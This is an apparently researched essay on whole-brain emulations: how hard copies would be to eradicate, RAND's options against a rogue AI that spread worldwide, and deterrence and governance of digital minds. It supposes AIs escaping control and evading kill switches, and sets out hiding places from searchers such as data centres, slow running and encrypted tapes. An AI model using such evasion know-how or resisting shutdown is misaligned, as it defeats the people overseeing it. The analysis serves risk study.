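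Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would have produced. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Teams writing emulators would likewise share difficult problems in neuroscience and computing, and would probably reuse some of the same code and chips.

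The experiment is more encouraging for emulations than its reputation suggests, because a population of emulations needs only one version to survive. Critics of multiple versions usually have in mind a system that takes a majority vote, such as an aircraft's controls, where two wrong answers out of three can be fatal. On each input in the experiment, at least 19 of the 27 programs gave the right answer. However, Knight and Leveson chose inputs at random, while an attacker would look for one that defeated as many versions as possible, or use a different attack on each version.

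Integrity checks can detect changes to a saved copy. A program can calculate a short fingerprint of the file, and even a one-bit change will produce a different fingerprint. By keeping the fingerprints offline, where an attacker can't replace them, the owner can detect tampering after the save. But a mind that was already damaged when the host saved it will still match its fingerprint. To find such damage, someone would have to start the copy on an isolated machine and test it.

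Most people would find it ethically troubling to start a mind for a test and then delete it. The emulations Hanson describes might object less, since they routinely make short-lived copies of themselves for a single task. A copy of the engineer could examine an older save and judge whether it still seemed like her, provided the malware had not altered that copy too.

### Attackers, defenders and AI

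Security specialists often combine several defences so that an attack must get past all of them. If each of D defences fails with chance p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of A attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − p^D)^A

If five independent defences each fail 10 per cent of the time, a single attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A thousand attempts have about a 1 per cent chance, and 100,000 have a 63 per cent chance. Two more defences would reduce the last figure to 1 per cent. Extra defences therefore help a great deal if they are independent, but so does being able to make many attempts easily, which helps the attacker. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure, and defenders may notice the first few attempts and fix the weakness.

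AI could make attempts much cheaper by doing work that would otherwise require skilled people. If each attempt cost $170, for example, 100,000 of them would cost $17 million, which many governments could afford.

AI can also help defenders. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

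It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists an overall advantage for attackers as a feature of cyberspace, but also lists the low impact and reversibility of cyber capabilities. A skilled attacker might well be able to erase every running copy of an emulation at a poorly defended host, along with any backups on the same network. If the engineer also had a backup on a glass plate in a disconnected vault, the attacker would have to find out where it was and send someone to break it.

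## How hard is it to remove something that copies itself and hides?

The glass plate in the vault protects the engineer only while her attackers don't know where it is. Anyone trying to eradicate a population of emulations would have to find every plate and every running copy, and be sure that none was left. People have spent decades trying to get rid of viruses and malicious software, which also copy themselves and are often hard to find. The comparison is imperfect. Emulations could plan how to avoid capture, but they would also be enormous, whereas a virus or a computer worm is small enough to go unnoticed almost anywhere.

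### Why people could eradicate smallpox

In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle gives three main conditions for eradicating a disease. Health workers need an intervention that stops it spreading and a practical test that detects infections before they spread. The pathogen must also depend on humans, meaning it has no other vertebrate host and can't multiply in the environment. In 1993 an international task force considered more than 80 diseases and judged that only six were eradicable.

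Smallpox met the conditions unusually well. According to *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research*, its vaccine gave lasting immunity, it had no animal host and its symptoms were obvious. Almost everyone who caught it developed a rash that a villager could recognise from a picture, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people nearby rather than the whole country. People usually fell ill within about two weeks of infection, then died or recovered, and nobody carried a hidden infection for years. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. After two years of searching without finding another, the World Health Organization could be confident that the disease was gone, and it certified the eradication in 1980.

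The smallpox campaign still came close to failing. D. A. Henderson, who led it, recalls wars, floods, refugees and obstructive bureaucracies in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, and says that success "hung in the balance on many occasions". The only other disease that people have eradicated is rinderpest, which infected cattle. *Eradicating the Scourge of Peste Des Petits Ruminants from the World* lists several things that helped in both cases, including that neither virus had long-term carriers or survived long outside its host.

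The smallpox virus, however, can last for decades in a freezer. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold official stocks. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. In 2014 staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow. Even if every vial were destroyed, someone might be able to rebuild the virus from its published genome. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA it had ordered by post.

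Public health specialists call smallpox eradicated because nobody catches it any more. Dowdle reserves "extinction" for an agent that no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory, and gives no example of one. Destroying every running and stored copy of an emulation would be extinction in Dowdle's sense, so the smallpox campaign is a precedent only for stopping the running copies.

### Why polio has lasted

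In 1988 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* credits the campaign with cutting cases by at least 99 per cent, from about 350,000 a year. The campaign has also eradicated two of the three types of wild poliovirus, as *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* notes, but type 1 survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) put the world total at 48 wild cases by 24 October 2026. Afghanistan had 42, compared with 21 in all of 2025, and Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that officials there blame the return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025, down from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). It still ran four large vaccination campaigns in 2026 that reached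 more than 45 million children.

Polio is harder to find than smallpox because only about 1 infection in 200 causes paralysis. The 48 cases therefore suggest nearly 10,000 infections, most of them in people who could spread the virus without knowing they had it.

The main polio vaccine also causes some cases of the disease, because it contains a weakened live virus that can spread from child to child and occasionally mutates into a form that paralyses. *Should there be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication?* says that the vaccine now causes many times more polio than the wild virus does. Caplan and Mamo (2024), in *The challenging concept of eradication*, warn that funders, health workers and governments may give up on such a long campaign before the last case.

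### Where emulations could hide

A running emulation would need large computers as smallpox needed human hosts, and there are far fewer large computers than people to search. On the lowest estimate, one emulation running at human speed would occupy 1,000 H100 processors and draw 0.7 megawatts. Someone would have to buy the processors and supply the electricity, all of which would turn into heat. In 2021, British police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham after a drone detected so much heat that they expected to find cannabis plants. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity.

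Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend that governments track computing resources so that they can detect an AI system that escapes control. The same records would help someone looking for emulations.

An emulation could make itself less conspicuous by running slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, it would need only one H100's worth of calculation, though still over a petabyte of memory or storage. It could also spread itself over thousands of hacked personal computers, but it would run slowly, and any of their owners might notice. The best hiding place is probably a large, legitimate data centre. In a centre that draws 100 megawatts, an unlisted emulation would increase power use by less than 1 per cent, and no one could tell from the electricity meter whether that power was running an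 emulation or another program.

Better hardware would also make the search harder. If the number of calculations per watt doubled every two years, the emulation's power use would fall from 0.7 megawatts to about 700 watts within 20 years, less than an electric kettle uses. This is physically possible, since the human brain needs only 20 watts. Searchers would then have to consider ordinary houses as well as data centres.

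Stored copies are harder to find even now. The 73 to 145 tapes that hold one mind would fit in a car boot, use no power and give off no heat. If they are encrypted, their contents look like random data. HIV is a closer comparison than smallpox, because it leaves dormant copies of its genes in long-lived cells where drugs can't remove them. A patient on treatment may have no detectable virus for years, yet the virus usually returns within weeks of stopping. Similarly, fifty years without a running emulation would not show that the tapes were gone.

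Searchers may also overlook a whole category of hiding place. *Towards the endgame and beyond* reported that cases of guinea worm disease had fallen by more than 99 per cent since 1986. The parasite seemed to need human hosts until health workers in Chad found it in large numbers of dogs.

But a stored copy can't act until someone loads it into a suitable computer, so searchers who couldn't find every tape could try to control every computer able to run a copy. This would work only as long as they kept it up, so it wouldn't meet Dowdle's definition of eradication, which requires that nobody needs to keep fighting the disease.

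### Worms and botnets that outlasted their removal

A computer can run an emulation again the day after it is deleted, whereas a vaccinated person stays immune for years. The nearest thing to a vaccine would be a lock in the processor or operating system that stopped emulations from running. Every machine that could run one would need the lock, and the history of computer worms suggests that some machines would go without it for a very long time.

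Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, is the best-documented case. It appeared in November 2008 and infected as many as 15 million machines, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it exploited, but a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). The worm also disabled Windows updates and blocked security websites.

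Every day, infected machines looked for instructions at 250 newly generated web addresses. The worm's makers needed to register only one, so defenders had to block all 250. An alliance of companies and researchers managed this on most days but made two small errors in March 2009, which let the makers install a new version on some machines. That version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines.

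The alliance still cut the makers off from most of the worm, and they eventually abandoned it. Although no one was defending Conficker and Microsoft distributed a free removal tool, the worm remained on nearly a million machines six years later. Asghari and colleagues found that infections fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country. Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect. At 37 per cent a year, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (July 2026) described old malware of this kind as a continuing problem on industrial computers.

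Conficker has probably survived more through neglect than by hiding well. It did little harm once its makers had lost control of it, so owners of infected computers and internet companies had little reason to remove it. An emulation occupying a thousand expensive processors would be much harder to ignore.

Emotet was malware whose operators sold other gangs access to the computers it infected. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced that authorities in eight countries had taken over its network of several hundred servers. In April 2021 police used those servers to delete Emotet from infected machines. But its makers wanted it back, and by November it had returned, this time spreading through TrickBot, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) whose operators had earlier benefited from Emotet's access.

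In December 2024 the German government seized the servers that controlled another botnet, BADBOX. Researchers described a successor, BADBOX 2.0, the following March. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reports that a non-profit has since cut nearly 3 million devices off from the criminals' servers. Criminals had infected some of these devices before they were sold. Police keep having to repeat such operations. In the fourth round of one international campaign, on 12 November 2026, they seized 235 servers and 257 web domains, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026).

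Botnets return because their builders are still free and still have the code. An emulation would be both the code and the builder, so a single surviving copy of a skilled programmer could start rebuilding.

### Missing one copy, and losing the race

The last few copies matter because even a thorough search can miss them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 hidden copies and searchers have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average they would miss ten, and their chance of finding all 1,000 would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. To have even a 50 per cent chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.93 per cent chance of finding each.

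Repeated searches would help a great deal if they were independent. The chance of having found every copy would be 90 per cent after two searches and 99.9 per cent after three. But searchers who use the same records and equipment tend to miss the same copies. For example, repeating a search of the records won't find a tape in a cellar that the records don't mention.

Survivors may also multiply between searches. Suppose each copy makes another at an average rate b, and searchers remove each copy at an average rate d. Let q be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either searchers remove the copy before it reproduces, which has a chance of d/(b + d), or it makes a second copy first, and then both lines have to die out. Therefore

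q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

The two solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. If searchers remove copies at least as fast as they multiply, q is 1 and extinction is certain. If copying is faster, q is d/b, and a population that starts with N copies has a (d/b)^N chance of dying out. If searchers remove copies at 90 per cent of the rate of copying, they still have a 35 per cent chance of eradicating ten copies by luck, but only about a 0.003 per cent chance of eradicating 100.

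Extinction can be certain and still take a long time. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each making one more a year on average, and searchers remove copies 10 per cent faster than new ones appear. After about 49 years, there would be a 50 per cent chance that none was left. If searchers removed copies twice as fast as new ones appeared, it would take less than seven years to reach the same chance.

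In practice neither rate would stay constant. Searchers would find the most exposed copies first, so d would fall over time. Copying would also slow once the emulations ran short of computers. The model also leaves out stored copies. If someone loads a forgotten tape after the searchers have disbanded, d is zero, and in the model the new population never dies out.

### Attacking the machines instead

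Someone could try to disable the computers and networks that all the copies use, instead of looking for every copy. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers three ways of doing this to an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

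The most destructive method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. A burst hundreds of kilometres up reaches a wide area, but the strongest fields require a burst below about 100 kilometres, which would expose only around 100,000 square kilometres to a pulse near full strength. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The result would still be uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, many data centres may be at least partly shielded, and no one can find out how well the method works without trying it.

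The pulses could wreck the power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI. The AI might then restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and suggests cutting power to particular data centres whose locations are known.

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. One way is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routing information that directs data to its destination, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Another is to disable the root servers of the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 root server operators have headquarters in the United States, but other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about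 a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be impossible in the time available, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, some 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables might still disrupt most traffic. All these measures would harm hospitals, banks, utilities and anyone else who relies on the network. They would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

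Vermeer's remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing time the AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them, and they might also escape control, much as the live polio vaccine sometimes causes polio. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to a rogue AI with no restrictions, though the hunter could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power.

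Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and therefore stresses prevention and advance planning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that simulated a meeting of senior American officials four times. Many participants thought that an effective response to widely spread rogue AI agents might be nearly impossible. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that AI companies were already building emergency shutdown systems, but that researchers did not know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them.

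Vermeer's point about collateral damage applies equally to emulations, since they would use the same power grids and networks as everyone else. An attack on all large computers would also kill or stop emulations that its planners had no quarrel with. The pessimism about feasibility applies less to emulations, because early ones would be much larger than AI models. A one-terabyte AI model takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while a two-petabyte emulation would take about six months. Slowing the internet could therefore almost stop emulations from copying themselves to new sites, even if it barely hindered an AI. Programs that used up processing time would also hurt emulations more than AI models, because each emulation needs so much of it.

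Vermeer also assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which the first emulations probably couldn't do. If they ran in a few known data centres, their opponents could stop them by cutting the power there, without nuclear weapons or a worldwide shutdown. Emulations small enough to run on household computers, with robots to maintain them, would be much more like the AI Vermeer describes. In either case, copies stored on tapes in a cupboard would survive all these attacks.

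## Would being hard to kill make emulations more dangerous?

An emulation with a backup copy stored far away has less to fear from a war than someone with only one body. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that groups of emulations who don't mind losing individual copies could be far more willing than humans to risk mass casualties. But nuclear strategists have long argued that forces able to survive an attack make war less likely. Both arguments are theoretical, though the strategists were reasoning about weapons and rivals that already existed.

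### Why emulations might accept deletion

Shulman begins with an employer who saves a rested, alert emulation, starts a fresh copy from that save for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. All the computing time then goes to a mind at its best, which Shulman thinks could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take under an hour or so. The employer could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the most successful and delete the rest. None of this works if the copies try to escape. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will accept deletion for the group's aims.

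Some people might accept deletion because they share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity matters, not personal identity. On that view, being deleted today is no worse than forgetting a day if a copy made last night carries on. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. But the survey question was about a successor, and Shulman concedes that a sibling copy, already living its own life, is a different case.

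Only a few emulations need to feel this way at first. If copying pushes wages down to the cost of running a mind, even a modest productivity advantage would let their group outbid everyone else for computers. A government could ban this, but a country that allowed it might soon outgrow the others. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to predominate unless some global authority prevents it. His prediction depends on the fierce competition that Hanson also forecasts, which regulation or slower growth would weaken.

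### A war that costs 90 per cent of the population

Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. For ordinary people this is a disaster, since each faces a 90 per cent chance of death. But a superorganism could treat the loss like any other round of deletion and replacement, and fill new computers with copies of the survivors.

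How soon it recovers depends on its factories. Growing back tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months if the number of computers doubles every month, but nearly seven years if it doubles every two years. Retaliation would hit the factories as well as the minds, and Japan's example in the Second World War suggests production could fall by much more than the share of capacity destroyed. Shulman expects the winner to rebuild with "the spoils of war", but completely destroying the other side would leave little to take except land and raw materials.

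An attacker gains much more from a digital attack than from a physical one, because it can use the computers of the emulations it erases. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative claims about how humans and digital minds might live together, contrasts this with massacring a human population, which destroys the country's production. Shulman's example is therefore more convincing if the attacker uses malware instead of the weapons he describes.

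The example also includes only two powers. If a third power of equal size stayed out of the war, the winner would end the war with a tenth of the third power's population, and would never catch up if both then grew at the same rate.

Willingness to die at work may not carry over to war either. An emulation whose employer deletes her at the end of a shift knows that the copy saved that morning still exists, but a war might destroy the saved copies too. If the whole group descends from one engineer, any surviving copy continues her line, but in a group with a thousand founders, many lines could end for good. Shulman's method for keeping members loyal is to test a saved state exhaustively, run copies of it, and delete each copy before experience changes its values. That suits a sentry better than a general, who has to remember a campaign that lasts for years.

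An enemy might still find something to threaten. Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. Individual copies make poor hostages if their group doesn't miss them. But a superorganism has aims, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions may have to target those aims, or the people who created its members. An enemy could threaten to destroy the saved states from which the group regrows, or to publish them so that anyone could run its best workers for free.

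The similarity between copies is another weakness. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone with an exact copy of a mind could experiment on it to find psychological vulnerabilities, then use them against every related copy. A group that could easily recover from losing 90 per cent of its members would still fear an attack that might reach them all.

### When survivability keeps the peace

Two rivals who both prefer peace may still fight if each fears being attacked first. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) analysed how such fears can reinforce each other, as one side worries that the other may strike, the other worries about that worry, and so on.

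A simple model shows what survivability does to this fear. Let peace be worth 1 to each side. Striking first is worth w, after the enemy has retaliated, and being struck first is worth a. If a government thinks there is a chance p that its rival will strike, waiting is worth (1 − p) + pa. Striking first is better when

p > (1 − w)/(1 − a)

With w at 0.8 and a at zero, a government would strike if it thought the chance of an attack was above 20 per cent. If it expects to survive an attack in fairly good shape, so that a is 0.7, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. It can then wait, and its rival, knowing this, has less to fear.

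But backups also raise w, because they help the attacker recover from retaliation. If w rises to 0.95 while a stays at 0.7, the threshold falls to 17 per cent, lower than it was without backups. If conquest is worth more than peace, as it is for Shulman's superorganism, w is above 1 and the government will strike even if it feels perfectly safe.

Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at RAND, pointed out in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence requires the ability to strike back after an attack, which is much harder to achieve than owning weapons. He considered another writer's claim that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a power with ten thousand missiles. Even in ten separate shelters, each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack. Any survivors would still need an order to retaliate, enough fuel to reach the target and a way past its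 defences.

By this standard, storing the engineer on a glass plate in a vault deters nobody, because she can't retaliate until somebody restarts her and gives her a weapon. Emulations could deter an attack only if some running copies, with weapons they controlled, were likely to survive it. They might have one advantage over humans, since a copy of a trusted commander could sit at every launch site and decide without waiting for a message, but that would also increase the number of places where a mistake could start a war.

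The defender must also know whom to strike. Bostrom and Shulman expect less stability if it becomes harder to tell who launched a cyberattack.

Human leaders may also be ready to absorb huge losses. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered very well. Its leaders might therefore have chosen to strike if they expected smaller losses than that and thought waiting was riskier. Rivals also don't always accept mutual vulnerability. Milne (2017) describes accepting it, and keeping only secure retaliatory forces, as just one of their long-term options. During the Cold War, both superpowers worked on more accurate missiles and on missile defences, which could have weakened the other's ability to retaliate.

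Backups should therefore make war less likely if both sides can retaliate after an attack, can identify the attacker and prefer peace to conquest. They make war more likely if an aggressor expects to capture working computers and regrow before anyone can take advantage of its losses. Bostrom and Shulman think rivals may be more likely to race for growth than to immediately launch an attack that would bring them heavy losses. A power that had grown far larger than the others could coerce them easily.

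### Officials who never change their minds

Dictatorships often weaken because the people who run them grow old, lose faith or refuse an order. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A regime staffed by emulations could avoid these problems. Shulman describes a government that saves the state of one thoroughly tested loyalist and copies it billions of times to fill its army, police and civil service. The government might have one such official for every resident, and it would regularly replace each copy with a fresh one so that the copy's views couldn't drift.

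The government could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or, in Shulman's words, "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Permanent totalitarianism would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition even if nobody died. Bostrom and Shulman add that a despot with such servants would have less need to please the elite or the public, and that war between countries might become more likely if governments could reliably prevent revolts against it.

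Keeping officials constant would make them worse at their jobs. If the government restored a policewoman to the same state every Monday, she would lose whatever she had learned that week. After fifty years she would need a long briefing to understand the technology, or even the slang, of the people she was watching. The government could train her and save a new copy, but her values might shift in training, so it would have to test her again. Her colleagues would share her blind spots. A competent rival could exploit these faults, but a world government would have no rivals and might last a very long time despite governing badly.

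A defeated regime might also return from a single stored copy, since its enemies could rarely be sure they had found every one. The copy would have no army and outdated knowledge, and would need somebody to supply a computer. If computers were cheap enough for the copies to double every month, there could still be a billion of them in two and a half years. Human movements also outlive their leaders, but they have to persuade each new follower. The victors might respond by monitoring every computer indefinitely, which would take much the same apparatus as the old regime had used.

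Shulman thinks the same stability could do a lot of good. Two hostile states might both want to ban a dangerous technology but refuse to let in each other's inspectors, who might be spies. With emulations, the states could form joint inspection teams from copies of both sides' officials and run them in an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Every inspector could raise the alarm independently, but only in short public messages that left no room for codes. The states would regularly reset the teams to their saved versions, so the inspectors would forget any secrets unrelated to a violation.

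Bostrom and Shulman warn that if two sides jointly build a "treaty bot", a digital mind designed to enforce an agreement, the more skilled side may hide a flaw that the other can't detect. They suggest letting the less skilled side design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, which works only if the less skilled side can build one that is good enough. They also think AI would help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them.

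Success would bring control over destructive competition. When small gains in productivity decide which groups survive, each group is under pressure to try risky alterations to its members' minds, even ones that may cause insanity or change their values. Shulman fears that this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless. A global authority, which Bostrom calls a "singleton", could forbid such experiments, but it could also impose bad values permanently. Shulman accepts that superorganisms make both outcomes more likely, and recommends selecting and testing the first emulations carefully so that whatever authority emerges has humane values. Bostrom and Shulman would put autonomous AI security forces under the joint control of several parties, and advise against making many permanent choices early.

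### Copies that nobody can call back

Being hard to eradicate can also be terrible for the emulation herself. A thief who copied the engineer's file could force her to work, as Hanson feared, and could also reset her whenever she resisted. Deleting every copy she controls wouldn't help the stolen one, and rescuers who raided one site couldn't know whether the thief had more copies elsewhere.

Bostrom and Shulman therefore say that pirating such software can be equivalent to kidnapping and human trafficking. They want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers, through something like child protective services. To limit the intrusion, a digital inspector could search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then forget everything else. Cryptography might still make some abuses easier to hide.

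*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* makes proposals on copying that go beyond theft. It wants rules against creating minds that won't have good lives, even with the consent of the person copied, because one unusually compliant person could agree to become an enormous exploited underclass. Copying would also upset democracy, since anyone able to mass-produce supporters could win a vote, so the paper would either regulate the practice or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Copies mass-produced illegally might have less political power than other minds, to remove the incentive for making them. The blog post *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* finds some of the paper's proposals too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they adapted a declaration of human rights to a world that no longer fits it.

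Laws can't protect an emulation on a computer that nobody knows about. In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes protecting her through her own code. She would live in a private virtual home, where she decides what she sees and hears and can pause herself for as long as she likes. A technique called indistinguishability obfuscation would scramble the program containing her and her home so that anyone could run it but nobody could read or alter what was inside.

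The scrambled program contains a secret key. At each step it checks that the engineer's saved state has a valid signature, decrypts the state, computes her next moment, then encrypts and signs the result. If a thief changed her memories, the signature would become invalid and the program would not run.

At present this protection would slow her down by a factor of about 10 billion, so running her in real time would take around 2,000 times the world's electricity supply, even on the lowest estimate of her needs. Christiano thinks better methods might cut the slowdown to a factor of two, but that 10 or 10,000 is also plausible. A factor of 10,000 would raise her power use from 0.7 megawatts to 7 gigawatts. Christiano expects that most digital people would never have this protection. Someone might also break the cryptography, find a fault in the home's software or persuade her to hand over her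 code.

Obfuscation alone doesn't stop a thief from rewinding an emulation. The thief could save her state and try a billion different conversations until one made her do what he wanted, and she would remember only the last. Christiano's remedy is a small tamper-resistant device that numbers and signs each input. Her home accepts only the input with the next number, so the thief can't return her to an earlier moment and try again. Christiano also sketches a version that uses a quantum computer instead of trusted hardware, and gives it at least an 85 per cent chance of working in principle. Neither version protects copies made before she installed it.

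This protection makes her easier to eradicate. An ordinary backup becomes useless, because restarting it with new inputs is a form of rewinding, which the device prevents. If the device breaks, nobody can sign her next input. She could prepare by authorising separate copies in advance, each tied to its own device and left paused in a vault. But each device would have to survive along with its copy, and an attacker who can't find the glass plate might destroy the device instead.

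### Colonies beyond the reach of government

Shulman expects emulations to try to form a global authority if they can, but warns that they would have to do it before spreading through space makes it infeasible. Otherwise, colonists who use almost all their resources to expand faster could outrun those who use theirs to live well, which Hanson called burning the cosmic commons. Bostrom and Shulman add that most of the Solar System's resources lie beyond Earth, so a society that claimed them could soon dwarf its rivals. They want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty.

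In a 2018 article for Nautilus, the philosopher Phil Torres argued that space colonies would endanger one another. Settlers would grow apart in body, mind and ideology until they could no longer understand or trust each other. Each colony would arm itself for defence, which would alarm its neighbours. No central government could keep order, since a message to a planet 20 light years away takes 20 years to arrive. Deterrence would fail too, because a victim might not know which of the many civilisations had attacked it, and some weapons might leave nobody to retaliate. Torres concluded that settlement should be postponed, and "the longer the delay, the better", as quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher.

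The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage over an expedition from another star, and could destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. He also expects uploaded minds to be more peaceful than humans, because they would leave behind the drives that natural selection produced. He says diversity will grow on Earth in any case, and he considers suppressing it a greater evil than the wars Torres fears.

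Ćirković is persuasive about invasion fleets but less so about emulations. He assumes that uploads would face no serious competition, while Shulman expects them to face more competition than any humans have. Ćirković also suggests that fanatics would find it easier to spread their beliefs by radio, perhaps as self-reproducing software, than by force. A biological colony may well have less to fear from such a signal than from an invasion, but a colony of emulations could lose its whole population to it.

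The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a broader case against expansion in *Dark Skies* (2020). Gottlieb (2023) lists Deudney's six dangers in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* Colonies could fight more destructive wars, turn asteroids into weapons, escape restrictions on dangerous technology, fall under totalitarian rule, diverge into alien species and create hazards nobody has yet imagined.

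Gottlieb answers several of these. Bases throughout the Solar System could intercept more natural asteroids and do so sooner, which might outweigh the danger of someone aiming an asteroid at Earth. People will modify their bodies and minds whether or not they leave Earth, and distant laboratories might make research into such changes safer. But he thinks the danger of war between estranged colonies may be real, and he supports settlement only tentatively.

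The distance at which government fails depends on how fast the citizens think. Gottlieb cites Kohler's estimate, based on past empires, that a state can't function if a one-way message takes more than about three months. For humans, Mars is well within that limit, while the nearest star, at 4.2 light years, is far outside it. For emulations running a thousand times faster, three months of experience pass in about 2.2 hours. In that time, light from the Sun gets past Saturn's orbit but doesn't reach Uranus's, and an average message to Mars would seem to take nearly nine days. Emulations could govern a larger region by slowing down, but only if they could persuade potential rebels to slow down too.

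Saved officials might extend the range further. Torres objects that the police would arrive too late, but Shulman's inspectors could travel with the colonists and enforce a treaty without waiting for orders from Earth. If the colonists left without inspectors, the authorities could install them only by catching up with the ship or by persuading the colonists to load a file from home, which a cautious colony might treat as an attack.

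## If emulations outlived biological humans, would humanity have survived?

Suppose emulations avoid these wars and dictatorships, and a pandemic then kills every biological human while a million emulations keep running at self-sufficient sites. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but intelligent life from Earth would survive. Philosophers disagree about whether the emulations would be conscious and whether any of the people they were copied from would still be alive. The answers affect how valuable emulations would be as insurance against extinction.

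### Who counts as "us"

Writers on existential risk often discuss the survival of "humanity" without saying who belongs to it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli argues that who belongs depends on what kind of thing each of us is. According to animalism, you are a human organism, while according to the psychological approach, you are a mind that a human organism normally sustains. If machines keep a patient's body alive after she has permanently lost her memory and all experience, she still exists according to animalism but not according to the psychological approach.

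Animalists would say that the pandemic had killed all of us, since an emulation is not an organism. The species might return if the emulations could raise children from frozen embryos. But they would need artificial wombs able to carry a whole pregnancy, which nobody has built, and something would have to keep refilling the liquid nitrogen that preserves the embryos. Supporters of the psychological approach could say that some of us had survived, if a computer can support the right kind of mind.

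Some leading writers on existential risk aren't attached to the species as such. Sauchelli quotes Ord, who would count any new kinds of moral agents we create as part of humanity, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who would not worry merely because our descendants had evolved into another species. Defining humanity as *Homo sapiens* plus any suitably related biological organisms would still exclude emulations, so people who think they could survive as uploads, as Bostrom presumably does, should reject that definition.

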